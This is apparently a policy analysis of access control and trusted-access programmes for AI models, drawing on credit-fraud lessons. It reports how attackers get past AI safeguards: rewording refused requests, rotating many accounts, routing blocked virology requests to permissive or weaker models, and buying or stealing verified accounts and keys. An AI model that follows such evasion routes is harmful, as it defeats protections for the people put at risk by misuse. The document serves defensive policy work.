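Resellers can charge so little partly because they get access for almost nothing. One reseller told customers that it pooled accounts holding $100 in free Amazon cloud credit and charged 5% to 15% of the official price. An error on its website revealed 881 users. According to Qian, others divide a $200 monthly subscription among several people, resell unused allowances or open accounts with stolen cards.

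Free credit rewards new accounts, so these resellers have little reason to keep an account for long. Friedman and Resnick's remedy for discarded names was to make newcomers earn good treatment, but a free trial rewards them immediately. At one AI video company that offered a trial, Okta recorded more than 105,000 automated sign-up attempts from 251 internet addresses. Okta's technical account dates these attempts from June 2023 to July 2026, but *Inside the underground market for AI access* (Kirk, 2026) gives a period of one month. The rate was therefore either about 90 attempts a day or about 3,500.

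Buyers often can't tell what they have bought. Researchers at CISPA, a German security institute, audited 17 proxy services and found widespread substitution of cheaper models. A model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with nearly 84% for the real model. Qian also reports claims that resellers save customers' conversations and sell them as training data, but could not verify how common this was. In its September report, Anthropic found that the Chinese company SenseTime had used conversations bought from outside vendors, which gives those claims some support.

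One seller offered Okta a "created" account at the video company for $40 and claimed that it was less likely to be shut down than a hacked one. The offer was a fraud, but the reasoning was sound, because a hacked account has an owner who may complain.

### People hired to pass identity checks

Anthropic introduced its document and selfie check in April 2026. Qian reports that agents for the grey market travel to poorer countries in Africa and Latin America to recruit people to complete such checks for someone else. Something similar happened earlier with Worldcoin, which identifies people by scanning their irises. Dealers obtained scans from people in Cambodia and Kenya and sold them for less than $30.

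Evidence of hired identities at AI companies is thin. Qian's account of the recruiting rests on informal conversations and desk research, and nobody has published a count of the accounts involved. The Worldcoin trade makes it plausible that people would sell their faces this way, but it doesn't show how many have done so for access to Claude.

A real person hired to pass an identity check can get through checks that would catch a synthetic identity. Someone hired in Nairobi has a genuine document, a matching face and a record with the issuing government, so they would pass even a perfect check. The check can't establish who will use the account afterwards. The person hired may also be harmed later. Qian warns that dealers can reuse the same face and papers to open fraudulent bank accounts.

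Criminals can also get real people to pass an identity check without paying them. Anthropic's September report describes a Russian-speaking group that tricked people into completing a genuine check and then took over the verified session. The group used this method against other online services, and Anthropic doesn't report that the group used it to obtain Claude accounts.

### Stolen sessions and keys

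After someone logs in, a website usually stores a session token in the browser so that the person doesn't have to enter a password on every page. Malicious software can copy that token. A thief with a valid copy can enter the account without a password or a second login step, which is a form of account takeover.

In August 2026, a vendor released data stolen from 5,871 infected computers for free on Telegram. Okta examined the data and found 561 different Anthropic session tokens from 404 computers; 164 of the tokens had not yet expired. It also found 2,937 encrypted login tokens, most of them from OpenAI, and 24 working API keys for AI services. An API key lets software use an account and may remain valid until its owner cancels it.

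These figures count stolen credentials, and Okta doesn't report how many accounts thieves entered. A company may cancel a token before it expires, or reject one used from an unfamiliar internet address. The sample was also small, since vendors give such data away to attract subscribers. Even so, someone who wanted an established AI account would not have needed to spend a year building one.

A thief who takes over an account gets the owner's whole genuine history and possibly an approval for sensitive work. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak members to use physical security keys, which protect the login but not a session stolen afterward. OpenAI's shorter sessions help more against session theft because they leave a thief less time. Browser makers have also begun to support tokens that work only on the device that received them, but websites have to adopt the method too.

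The owner may not notice the theft until the bill arrives. Kirk describes a software architect who was billed $25,000 and an organisation that was billed nearly $1 million.

Stolen credentials also hide the user. In spring 2026, a French-speaking activist attacked European political organisations for a month using only stolen API keys. The attacker's software rotated the keys so that the malicious requests mixed with the owners' normal traffic. People linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters used one stolen key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. Anthropic explains that investigators may attribute such activity to the key's rightful owner, but it doesn't report that Claude refused less because of the owners' good records.

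Some attackers want privileged access. Anthropic found groups trying to reach restricted models through AI suppliers, evaluators and trusted-access programmes. One group stole a supplier's keys and then attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach a Claude model Anthropic had not yet released. The group looked for someone who already had approval rather than trying to earn it. Every attempt to reach the model failed.

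### What attackers do when a model refuses

An attacker whose request is refused usually has a quicker option than building a good record. Some describe the work differently. For example, a Turkish company built a system for manipulating Malaysian elections but presented it as a defence against disinformation. When Claude refused parts of the job, the user proposed milder wording and kept building.

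Other operators split their work across accounts or companies. A man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, avoiding usage limits and detection. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different companies' models at different stages of an operation. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a probably Russian influence operation that had returned after an earlier disruption and used ChatGPT to write prompts apparently meant for other video models. When an operation uses several companies' models, each company sees only part of it. Sharing information can help. For example, a tip from OpenAI about users returning to its platform led Anthropic to a political campaign in Kenya.

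Biology offers the closest test, because the safeguards there are strict and some users badly want the answers. Anthropic's September report describes three cases:

- **Another company's model.** A platform served dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. After Claude's safeguards blocked work on making a virus more transmissible, the platform's developer arranged for sensitive requests to go to more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator was back within days and later used new identities.
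- **A weaker model.** A researcher studying dangerous bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with older or smaller Claude models, which had weaker safeguards. Anthropic judges that they gave limited help.
- **A new account.** Someone used Claude to draft a grant application about the family of viruses that includes smallpox. The account was a reseller's, opened shortly before and shared by more than a dozen customers. The work took about an hour, and the safeguards didn't block it because it fell outside what they were designed to stop.

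None of these people needed an old account. The bird-flu researcher built up several weeks of history, but Anthropic attributes the answers to the choice of model.

An attacker may also have real professional credentials. One person linked to ShinyHunters claimed to have received rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting software flaws to companies they had broken into and extorted. If the claim is true, this person had earned the kind of credit that can count towards Anthropic's Red Team Access, although Anthropic doesn't report that they applied.

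### Whether anyone has seasoned an AI account

None of these cases shows anyone behaving well on an AI account to get looser safeguards for a later harmful request. But the people involved do know how to age accounts. The Malaysian system managed more than 1,000 fake accounts on X and made each one look active for a while before using it. The Russian-speaking group that intercepted identity checks also stored verified accounts at exchanges and marketplaces for later operations. Okta lists ageing as a general reason for creating fake accounts.

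Seasoning may be rare because OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules offer no reward for it. Switching models or buying an account is also faster.

Sleeper accounts may also be rare in the reports because companies would struggle to detect them. Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, which its automated safeguards and investigators had identified. A sleeper account has done nothing yet for either to find. If its owner then asks one harmful question, investigators may think that a long-standing customer has changed or that someone has stolen the account. If a system allows the request because of the account's good record, there may be no alert.

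Even active abuse can be hard to recognise from the conversations. In April 2026, a Chinese company used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personalities on dating apps that told users they were talking to real people. Each exchange looked like ordinary role-play and did not reveal the deception. The biology platform hid its requests by using a service that kept no record of them, which would leave a company with little history to examine.

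The published cases are also not a representative sample. Anthropic chose the cases in its September report as the most notable and novel, and it seldom gives the age of the accounts. A company could learn more by measuring how long accounts behaved well before their first serious violation and comparing this with the histories of ordinary accounts. An unusual number of long, clean records followed by a sudden dangerous request would suggest seasoning, although stolen accounts could produce the same pattern.

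The lack of cases is weak evidence that seasoning is rare. A better reason to think so is that seasoning currently brings attackers no reward, but that could change. Anthropic concludes from its biology cases that safe access to sensitive help will require "account and institutional signals" of a user's legitimacy. If a clean account history becomes one of those signals, attackers will have a reason to build one.

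## Honest users with short or unusual histories

If AI companies start to reward long, clean histories, they will put honest people without them at a disadvantage. Lenders already have this problem, because a recent immigrant or an eighteen-year-old applying for a first credit card looks much like a new synthetic identity.

The Federal Reserve warns that lenders who look only at the length of a credit history may turn away legitimate customers, such as immigrants and people who have recently come out of poverty or prison. It advises lenders to combine several kinds of information about a customer.

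Some honest people also behave like someone using a synthetic identity. In the speech *Unlocking Opportunities for Workers and Entrepreneurs with a Criminal Record*, Federal Reserve governor Barr (2026) cites a survey in which people who had been in prison were 10 percentage points more likely than others to have applied for credit in the past year, and 16 points less confident of getting it. Someone in this position may well try one lender after another, which is also how Sam's maker got his first account.

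### Adults without a usable credit record

One in eight American adults had no credit score in December 2020, according to the newest official estimates, from the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Kambara (2025), in *Technical correction and update to the CFPB's credit invisibles estimate*, calculates that 7.0 million adults (2.7%) had no credit record and about 25 million (9.8%) had a record but no score.

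Most of the people with an unscored record were not new to credit. 5.9% of adults had files with no recent activity, and 3.9% had files with too little payment history. Someone who borrowed for decades, paid everything off and stopped using credit can become as hard to score as a newcomer. A newcomer can't get a score sooner by paying perfectly, because a FICO score requires at least one account that is six months old and one that a lender has reported on in the past six months, according to the Federal Reserve's *Alternative Data* (2025).

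These people are hard to count. In 2015 the bureau estimated that 25.9 million adults had no credit record in 2010, but Kambara now puts the figure for that year at 13.5 million. The earlier data left out files that contained only deferred student loans, debts in collection or closed accounts. Synthetic identities could make the estimate too low. The bureau subtracts the number of credit files from the number of adults, so each invented person with a lasting file would reduce the estimate by one. Kambara excludes files that contain only enquiries and files that disappear within four years, which should remove some invented people but not those with long-established files.

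People without a score often can't borrow from a bank and may turn to much more expensive credit. A two-week payday loan costs the equivalent of nearly 400% a year. A bank that lent $500 at 36% a year and collected it in three instalments would earn only about $30. Until recently, that would not have covered the cost of having someone review the applicant's finances.

Software can now do this work cheaply, using bank-account records that the applicant agrees to share. The Federal Reserve matches the main parts of a credit score with counterparts in those records, such as overdrafts for missed payments and the age of the bank account for the length of the credit history. Lenders can use the records to find "invisible primes", people with short credit histories and low scores who are unlikely to default.

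For a lender worried about synthetic identities, the source of deposits matters more than the balance. Sam's maker can move his own money into Sam's account every month, but wages from an established employer involve somebody else. The New Jersey ring could presumably have paid wages through its sham companies, at some extra cost. Bank records also don't help people without a bank account, and Barr notes that people with a conviction are less likely to have one. Many of the new scoring models haven't been through a full business cycle, so lenders don't know how well they will work in a recession.

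### Why most flags can be wrong

Lenders' fraud tools can flag more honest applicants than fraudulent ones, and the problem gets worse as fraud becomes rarer. Suppose an AI company has one million accounts, of which 1,000 are hostile, and its detector catches 90% of the hostile accounts and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. It would flag 900 hostile accounts and 9,990 honest ones, so only about 8% of its flags would be correct. Suspending every flagged account would lock out about 11 honest users for every hostile one.

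Now suppose the company runs a second, equally accurate check on the flagged accounts and acts only on those that fail both. The benefit depends on whether the two checks are independent, meaning that honest users who fail the first are no more likely than other honest users to fail the second.

| Checks an account must fail | Hostile accounts caught | Honest accounts caught | Share of flags that are right |
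|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 900 | 9,990 | 8% |
| Two independent checks | 810 | About 100 | 89% |
| Two checks with overlapping errors | 810 | 4,995 | 14% |

The second check lets 90 more hostile accounts through, but if it is independent of the first, it clears nearly all the honest users. In the last row, half of the honest users who fail the first check also fail the second, because both checks react to the same thing. For example, a recent immigrant may have opened an account and got a phone number in the same week, so checking the age of each would create this overlap. A passport check would be more useful, since the immigrant's passport is probably in order even though the account and phone number are new.

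The average error rate can also hide differences between groups of honest users. Suppose 5% of honest users have short or unusual histories and the detector flags 10% of them. They would account for half of the 9,990 false alarms, and the error rate for other honest users would be about 0.5%, but the company would still measure an average of 1%.

### False flags at AI companies

When OpenAI launched its trusted-access programme in February 2026, it warned that its safeguards might affect developers and security professionals while it adjusted its classifiers. That month, a bug reportedly caused OpenAI to flag some Codex users for cyber abuse by mistake. *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the technology forum Hacker News, includes a log from 12 February in which the older GPT-5.2 answered a request from a user who had chosen GPT-5.3-Codex. The user reported that this happened again even though they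 had verified their identity with OpenAI. The log doesn't show why GPT-5.2 answered, so it doesn't establish that the bug was responsible.

The evidence for a failure in June is stronger, because OpenAI itself announced that an issue had caused some accounts to be "incorrectly suspended". Pingoru's *Some users may experience issues accessing OpenAI accounts* (2026), which reproduces OpenAI's updates, shows that the incident lasted nearly 17 hours, from 5 to 6 June. OpenAI declared its services recovered after less than three hours, but was still finding more affected users that evening. It did not say how many accounts it had suspended.

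Individual users have described other cases on OpenAI's developer forum. Outsiders can't check these reports, and people who have had no trouble seldom post, so the reports show what can go wrong but not how often it does. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False “Cyber Abuse” Warning Email*, horiyuko157 reported using Codex only for ordinary web pages and a tool for editing them. A staff member replied that the editing tool might have resembled misuse to an automated system, but only a manual review could confirm this. A developer of business software pointed out in *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement* that many ordinary products need login systems, backups and administrative tools.

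*Codex "Cyber Abuse" False Positive* (2026) reports that a team lost its account on 21 June after scanning its own app for vulnerabilities. That is legitimate work, but an attacker would use similar techniques on someone else's app, and OpenAI may be unable to tell from the requests who owns the target. *Possible False Positive Detection During a Codex Development Workflow* describes a user who suspected that working through a remote desktop and several devices had led to a suspension. If so, OpenAI may have mistaken one person with several computers for several people sharing an account, which is common in the grey market.

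A long history did not necessarily keep users from losing access. In *Reports of Widespread False-Positive Account Suspensions*, someone who had paid for OpenAI's services for more than three years describes being locked out on 25 June, four days after renewing. This fits OpenAI's published rules, under which a clean record brings no extra leniency.

#### Adults in teen mode

ChatGPT's age prediction can mistake an adult for a teenager, and OpenAI admits that the system is "not perfect". Account age is one of the signals, so the system has less evidence about an adult who has just joined. OpenAI emails users when a new prediction moves them out of the adult version, and they can keep using ChatGPT with the teenage protections on. They lose access to some content and features, but this harms them much less than a suspension would.

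Adults can correct the error by verifying their age, but OpenAI does not offer this to every account. For a time, a bug in its mobile apps showed the option to people who could not use it.

#### Researchers without an employer

Trusted access should help people whose legitimate work looks dangerous, but its rules favour people with an employer. In biology, OpenAI may accept eligible researchers at approved organisations, which leaves out scientists who work alone. In cybersecurity, Daybreak requires individuals to have a physical security key, while organisations can instead confirm to OpenAI that their sign-in system resists phishing. OpenAI also does not offer Daybreak in every region.

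Anthropic accepts independent researchers, volunteer open-source maintainers and bug bounty hunters, but only for Defense Access. Someone hired to attack a client's system with permission needs Red Team Access, which is open only to organisations. Registering a one-person firm might not be enough, because the route for small firms without accreditation requires two certified testers.

These rules exist because an organisation can supervise its staff and has a reputation to lose, whereas an individual's identity document shows only who they are. But a careful researcher who works alone cannot offer an organisation's supervision or reputation as evidence, however long they have behaved well.

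### Privacy

A company can judge an account by its history only if it keeps that history. Anthropic exempts some organisations in its Cyber Verification Program from its data-retention rule, and it plans to let eligible organisations store the data in cloud systems they control. An independent researcher has neither option. Customers approved for OpenAI's trusted access have to arrange zero data retention separately if they want it.

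This matters most to people who handle other people's secrets. A researcher who asks Claude about an unfixed flaw leaves a description of it in the record. Deleting the conversation at once would make it harder for a thief to find the flaw there, but also harder for the company to notice a member misusing the programme.

Identity checks create another set of sensitive records. OpenAI says the document or selfie for an age check goes only to Persona, which deletes it within seven days. Users may cover identity numbers on the document before uploading it. These measures reduce the damage a breach could do, but files could still leak during those seven days, and a user whose selfie leaks can't change their face as they would a password.

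Users who object to OpenAI inferring their age from the topics they discuss and when they are active can stop the predictions by verifying their age, if their account is eligible. But verification requires showing Persona their face or a document. OpenAI also accepts objections by email.

Users can find it hard to contest a judgement when they don't know what it was based on. If someone fails verification for Daybreak, OpenAI's support staff can't describe the checks behind the result. The business-software developer wanted to know which request had caused the warning, which policy it concerned and what to avoid in future. These answers would help an honest developer, but an attacker could use them to rewrite a request until it passed. The Social Security Administration had a similar worry when it refused to explain its "no" answers to lenders.

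Both AI companies acknowledge errors in general terms. Anthropic warns that approved members may still find legitimate security work blocked while it tries to reduce false positives. Neither company gives an error rate alongside these admissions, so a user can't judge whether a flag is more likely to be right or wrong.

### Appeals

Under the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, a lender that refuses someone because of a credit report must tell them which bureau supplied it. The applicant can then get a free copy and dispute any errors. The bureau generally has 30 days to investigate, and it must correct or delete anything it finds to be wrong or can't verify.

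These rights don't guarantee a correction. PYMNTS's *Credit Reporting Breakdowns Drive CFPB Complaint Wave* describes a Consumer Financial Protection Bureau report, which found that complaints had roughly doubled each year since 2023. In 2025, companies gave only an administrative response to about 540,800 complaints because fraud, scams or identity theft prevented them from confirming that the person was a customer. Some of those complaints may have been dishonest, but the same confusion over identity that damaged a real victim's record may also prevent the victim from getting it corrected.

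AI companies set their own procedures. If OpenAI puts extra checks on an account, clicking the thumbs-down button does not remove them. If it repeatedly blocks a user's legitimate requests, the user can contact support with the exact message, the model, the time and a short description of the task. People who receive a warning can appeal through a form, but a staff member told one user, horiyuko157, that the review team might not be able to give details of what the system had detected. Anthropic lets rejected applicants to its cyber programme reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence.

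Waiting for an appeal can harm even a user who eventually wins it. In *Account Suspension Appeal*, a computer science student describes losing access to research notes and saved conversations during the June suspensions and going days without a reply to emailed appeals.

OpenAI can also make a rejection final. Madbaron (2026), in *Banned for no reason, terrible support*, complained that an immediate appeal had failed, while people who had waited got their accounts back when OpenAI fixed the fault. A staff member replied that OpenAI had banned this account a day before the mass suspensions and that a specialised team had reviewed the case manually. Outsiders can't tell who was right. The staff member also confirmed that support can't reverse a final decision or begin a second review. If OpenAI discovers a fault in a detector after rejecting someone's appeal, it therefore has to find and reopen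 the case itself.

Easier appeals would help honest users, but hostile users can appeal too. In the example of a million accounts, suppose all 10,890 flagged users appeal and a reviewer spends 15 minutes on each case. The reviews would take more than 2,700 hours, or about 68 forty-hour weeks. If the company avoided that work by restoring everyone who appealed, it would also readmit the 900 hostile users.

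Someone with hundreds of accounts can also try a different explanation in each appeal and use whichever succeeds for the rest, while an honest person with one account may get only one attempt. Fraudsters already exploit lenders' procedures by sending more false claims of identity theft than staff can investigate before the legal deadline. A deadline protects honest people from being ignored, but it also rewards people who flood the system if the company must decide in the user's favour when time runs out. The Fair Credit Reporting Act partly addresses this by letting a bureau reject a dispute it reasonably considers frivolous, provided it notifies the person and explains why.

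An AI company could ask people for an identity document when they appeal. Someone appealing for 300 accounts would then need 300 convincing identities, which would be far harder to produce than 300 written explanations. An honest user with a valid passport would lose only a few minutes and some privacy, but one without papers the company accepts would have no way to appeal.

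## Which lessons carry over to AI accounts

Lenders' experience with synthetic identities is useful to AI companies only where the two risks are alike, and they differ most in how much harm a mistake can do. When Sam's maker busts out, the lender loses roughly the credit limit, or about twice that if it restores credit before a payment clears. The lender bears this loss itself and soon learns of it from missed payments, even if it mistakes the cause.

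A dangerous answer has no such limit. If an AI assistant helps someone break into a hospital's computers, the harm falls on patients, and the AI company can't take the answer back. It may never learn that the attack happened or which account was used to get the help.

### How the two risks differ

The size of the possible loss determines how sure a company needs to be that a user is honest. Suppose a lender earns $300 from each honest customer and loses $15,000 to each fraudster. It breaks even when about 2% of its customers are fraudsters. Now suppose a sensitive answer is worth $100 to an honest user but lets a hostile one do $10 million of damage. Giving the answer does more good than harm only if fewer than one in 100,000 recipients are hostile.

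If 1% of accounts are hostile to begin with, the AI company needs evidence that multiplies the odds of honesty by about 1,000. In the earlier example, two years of on-time payments multiplied those odds by almost 8, and the increase was that large only because the fraudsters were careless.

An AI company would also struggle to test a trust score. Lenders can compare credit scores with later defaults, although they often mislabel fraud. An AI company seldom finds out what people did with its answers, so it could rely on a bad score for years without noticing.

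The company also doesn't bear all the harm it causes, so it has less reason to be careful. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) argue in *Know Your Scientist* that companies offering AI tools for biology still have a motive to prevent misuse, because a prominent case could damage their reputation and bring a regulatory backlash. That motive is weaker when nobody can trace the harm to a particular company.

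In other ways, the AI company has an easier job than a lender. A lender earns nothing until it lends, but an assistant can handle nearly all requests without extending special trust. Wybitul estimated that even a crude rule covering every question about pathogens would affect fewer than 1% of queries. The company also sees each request before answering and can offer part of what the user wants, whereas a card issuer usually knows which shop it is paying but not what the customer will do with the goods.

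Some harmful projects also face barriers outside the company. Feldman and colleagues point out that an AI-designed biological sequence can't hurt anyone until someone physically makes it, and that firms selling synthetic DNA can screen orders. A computer attack doesn't need that kind of supplier. Overall, an account's age is less useful to an AI company than to a lender, and the company can more easily do without it.

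### What AI companies can copy or adapt

#### Set limits by harm, not by tenure

In the cashing-in model, lowering the maximum an account could take reduced the fraudster's payoff far more than better detection did. An AI company can apply the same idea by basing the evidence it requires on how much harm an answer could do if misused, however old the account is.

*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) proposes narrower and more conditional access to AI systems as they become more capable and potentially harmful. Anonymous users could use educational AI, identified users could use research tools, and only vetted organisations could use the most powerful systems. NTI, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological threats, also bases its tiers on each tool's risk in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026).

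OpenAI and Anthropic already set limits this way in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login system. GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of them with ordinary safeguards and 2.0% with Daybreak Blue access, while GPT-5.6-Cyber, available in the Red tier, completed 95.0%. For these requests, a stolen Red account would have been far more useful to an attacker than a stolen Blue account, which would have been little better than an ordinary one. Anthropic also prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion and the mass destruction of data.

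Under such limits, honest users get no reward for a long record, and a few can't get all the help they need for legitimate work.

#### Confine trust to a purpose, a person and a project

A marketplace seller's ratings for phone cases are weak evidence of how they will handle laptops, as is approval for security work when the same user makes a request in biology. Anthropic's approval for security work therefore changes only its cyber safeguards. It applies to one Anthropic organisation, even if the applicant runs several, and covers work on the applicant's own systems but not on clients' systems. Anthropic advises administrators to keep each level of access in its own workspace or role and to give access only to staff who need it.

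This takes administrative work, and some products don't allow it. On Claude's Team plan, for example, approval covers every user. It is also hard to confirm that a project is what the user claims. *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails* (Johnson, 2026) reports that OpenAI trained the model to follow instructions about which parts of a company's systems it may touch. That should help keep an agent from straying into someone else's computers, but it does little about a user who lies about what they have permission to test.

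#### Let trust expire

Evidence about approved people becomes less reliable over time because they change jobs, lose their accounts to thieves or sell them. A time limit helps with this and also reduces how long a thief can benefit. Anthropic requires members of its cyber programme who use API keys to replace them at least every seven days, and from 15 December 2026 it will stop accepting long-lived keys even in the lowest tier. Someone linked to ShinyHunters used a stolen key for about three weeks, which a seven-day limit would have cut short.

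Anthropic can review or withdraw an approval at any time, but its published rules set no fixed date for members to requalify. Regular rechecks would catch more accounts that had changed hands, but each one could also reject an honest member. If a check wrongly rejects 2% of honest people and its errors are independent, five annual checks will reject almost 10% of them at least once.

OpenAI's verification fault in August showed how rechecking people can go wrong. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), a forum user describes having approval for more than a month, losing it because of the fault and then failing the new check. Outsiders can't tell whether the approval or the later failure was correct. OpenAI said at the time that it did not allow retries or appeals after a failed Daybreak verification. A company that rechecks people regularly needs to offer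 a better remedy for failed checks.

#### Check again when the stakes are high

A sleeper account may give no warning before it turns harmful, so the company needs a check when the account makes a dangerous request. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* describes a permission check that starts only when someone tries to use a sensitive capability, so more people can use the model for everything else. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), which discusses how to give cyber defenders better access to AI than attackers, lists detecting such requests as an area that needs more research.

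OpenAI has adopted parts of this approach. According to Johnson, company officials told reporters that GPT-6 Cyber would check in with OpenAI more often when a user requested high-risk actions. In Codex, an automatic reviewer can examine an agent's action before the agent carries it out.

The company's choice of check matters as much as its timing. Asking for a security key again may stop someone who has stolen an account, but a fraudster who has owned the account from the start will have the key. Feldman and colleagues suggest comparing the request with the user's stated purpose. A scientist developing an influenza vaccine has a good reason to generate sequences that resemble viral proteins. Someone who signed up to study mitochondrial genomes would have to explain the same request to a human reviewer.

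These checks interrupt honest work, which is especially inconvenient when an agent is running overnight. Wybitul suggests refusing when the system is confident that a request needs permission, and answering with extra logging or review when it is unsure.

#### Tie trust to something the seller can't hand over

An account's history passes to whoever buys the account. So does a physical security key, if the seller puts it in the post.

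A job is harder to transfer than a credit history. Anthropic's Red Team Access requires company-domain accounts, devices controlled by the organisation and background checks. A tester who sold their login would risk their job, and the employer could cancel the login. Feldman and colleagues want research institutions to vouch for individual scientists, and to risk losing their own access if they repeatedly vouch for people who cause trouble. The institution would have a continuing reason to supervise the scientist, unlike a cardholder who rents out a credit history for a fee.

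This disadvantages people who work alone. Feldman and colleagues would let an institution sponsor an independent researcher, but a capable researcher whom institutions don't know may not find anyone willing to take responsibility for them.

#### Judge linked accounts together

A per-account limit does little if the same person has thirty accounts. If each account can receive ten borderline answers a month, that person can receive 300 and assemble them into something the company would have refused to provide. The company should therefore add up the risk across accounts that appear to belong to the same person.

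Anthropic did this when it identified the distillation campaigns. But those campaigns involved thousands of similar requests, and a careful person with five accounts would leave far less evidence. Students who share a university network could also look like one operator, so a shared connection alone is a poor reason to suspend anyone, though it might justify a closer look at a dangerous request.

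#### Publish the requirements but not the alarms

Because Wikipedia's threshold of 500 edits was public, people knew exactly how many trivial edits to make. An AI company that announced a similar threshold for looser safeguards would have the same problem. But honest applicants need to know what is expected of them, and NTI calls for "transparent, defensible, and consistently applied criteria" for establishing that a user is legitimate.

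A company can safely publish a requirement if knowing about it doesn't make meeting it fraudulently much easier. Anthropic lists the accreditations that support an application for Red Team Access, and a fraudster who reads the list still has to obtain one. The company has better reason to hide the number of suspicious requests that triggers a review, because a user who knew it could stay just below it.

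Even there, secrecy may leave honest users unsure what to correct. Secret thresholds are much fairer when a person who can see the evidence reviews disputed decisions.

#### Share findings between companies

A user banned by one AI company can move to another, as fraudsters move between banks. Feldman and colleagues propose a shared list of people and institutions that have lost access to biological AI tools through misuse. Anthropic already shares technical indicators of distillation campaigns with other AI companies, cloud providers and the authorities, which is narrower than sharing a list of banned people.

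A shared list would also spread mistakes, because someone wrongly banned by one company could lose access everywhere. Companies that jointly agreed to refuse a customer might face questions under competition law. It would be safer for companies to share the evidence but decide separately, and to give the person one place to correct the record.

The experts whom the Federal Reserve interviewed suggested that a bank could confirm with a central repository that a customer meets an age requirement, without seeing the customer's details. An AI company could similarly ask a repository whether another provider had confirmed misuse by a verified person. The experts also warned that fraudsters might use privacy laws to delete data about a synthetic identity, so the repository would need rules on what it could keep after a deletion request.

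#### Record misuse as misuse

Lenders weaken their own fraud detection when they book a bust-out as an ordinary bad debt. An AI company could make the same mistake by closing a hostile account for an unpaid bill and recording only that reason. It also needs to distinguish misuse by an account's owner from misuse by a thief, or the victim of an account takeover could end up on a shared list.

Outsiders can't tell how OpenAI and Anthropic label most of the accounts they close. Accurate labeling takes staff time and access to customers' work. In autumn 2026, OpenAI told Daybreak Blue members that it would use data from their personal accounts to improve its models and safeguards, even if they had opted out of sharing. Security researchers objected that their work might train a competitor to their businesses. Johnson reports that OpenAI's safety lead, Fouad Matin, then said members could still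 opt out of model training and that the company wanted the data only to prevent abuse.

### One request under three policies

Two AI accounts could each have a two-year record without a warning. A security researcher has used one the whole time, but the owner of the other sold it last week to someone who wants to break into a company. Both users might ask the assistant for a working exploit for a published software flaw, and then ask it to run the exploit against a live website.

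OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes how GPT-5.5 with ordinary access declined to write an exploit and offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. With trusted access, it wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on, but declined to attack a live target. GPT-5.5-Cyber agreed to set up the live test as well.

Now suppose that 1,000 researchers and 50 buyers make both requests, all from accounts with equally good records. The company could choose among three policies:

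- **History only.** Two clean years unlock both kinds of help.
- **Verification only.** An identity check at the time of the request unlocks both. In this example, 5% of the researchers lack acceptable documents, and 10% of the buyers find someone to pass the check for them.
- **Both, with a cap.** Users must pass the identity check, and a sudden change in how an account is used leads to a human review. The reviewers clear every honest user and catch two of the five remaining buyers. A live test also requires proof that the website's owner agreed, which 80% of the verified researchers and one of the last three buyers can supply.

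| Policy | Researchers who get the exploit | Buyers who get the exploit | Researchers who get the live test | Buyers who get the live test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| History only | 1,000 | 50 | 1,000 | 50 |
| Verification only | 950 | 5 | 950 | 5 |
| Both, with a cap | 950 | 3 | 760 | 1 |

The numbers are invented, but the first row follows from the set-up, because a policy based only on the record has to treat two accounts with the same record alike. Such a policy serves every researcher here without requiring documents, but it also serves every buyer, and it would refuse an equally honest researcher who joined last week.

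Verification stops most of the buyers, but it also blocks 50 researchers who lack the right documents. It works only if the company checks at the time of the request. If the company had verified the original owners when they signed up and never checked again, all 50 buyers would have inherited the approval. Verification also doesn't stop a real researcher from attacking a website without permission.

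The combined policy stops four more live attacks than verification alone but also denies a live test to 190 more researchers. That is worthwhile only if preventing one attack matters more than allowing about 48 legitimate tests. Preventing an attack on a hospital clearly matters more, but requiring extra proof for a request that could cause only minor damage would do more harm than good. The cap should therefore depend on how much harm a request could cause.

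### Arguments against tiered access

Dishonest users can hire someone to pass an identity check, and the trade in Worldcoin iris scans suggests that this may be cheap. More demanding checks have weaknesses too. Feldman and colleagues concede that a government could set up a front institution and that an insider with a real research job could misuse a tool slowly and carefully. They reply that banks have found ways to detect criminals behind complicated ownership structures. Such detection can take years, as it did with the New Jersey ring and its 80 sham companies.

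This is a serious objection to any scheme that unlocks everything after one identity check. It is a weaker objection to a scheme with a cap, because paying someone to pass the check would not by itself let the buyer carry out a live attack.

Strict rules may also drive people to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without an account. Feldman and colleagues accept that their proposal cannot work for these models and conclude that developers should not release biological AI tools openly. In February 2026, OpenAI expected many models with cyber capabilities, including open-weight ones, to be widely available soon.

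A restriction achieves little if an equally capable model is available elsewhere. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models after a US government directive barred foreign nationals from using them. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of research on one of them, Fable, and said it found no risks beyond those of other public models, including Chinese ones (*OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*, Winnipeg Free Press, 2026). Stamos was criticising a government restriction on a whole model, but the same reasoning applies to restrictions on individual accounts. A company should reserve its strictest checks for help that people can't easily get elsewhere, and revise them as other models improve.

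Tiered access also gives AI companies power over who can do certain work. Matin told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026). Yet OpenAI was limiting initial access to vetted security vendors, organisations and researchers. SecurityBrief reported that access could be narrower when OpenAI knew less about users or their purpose, including under some no-retention settings. A researcher who wanted more privacy might therefore get less help.

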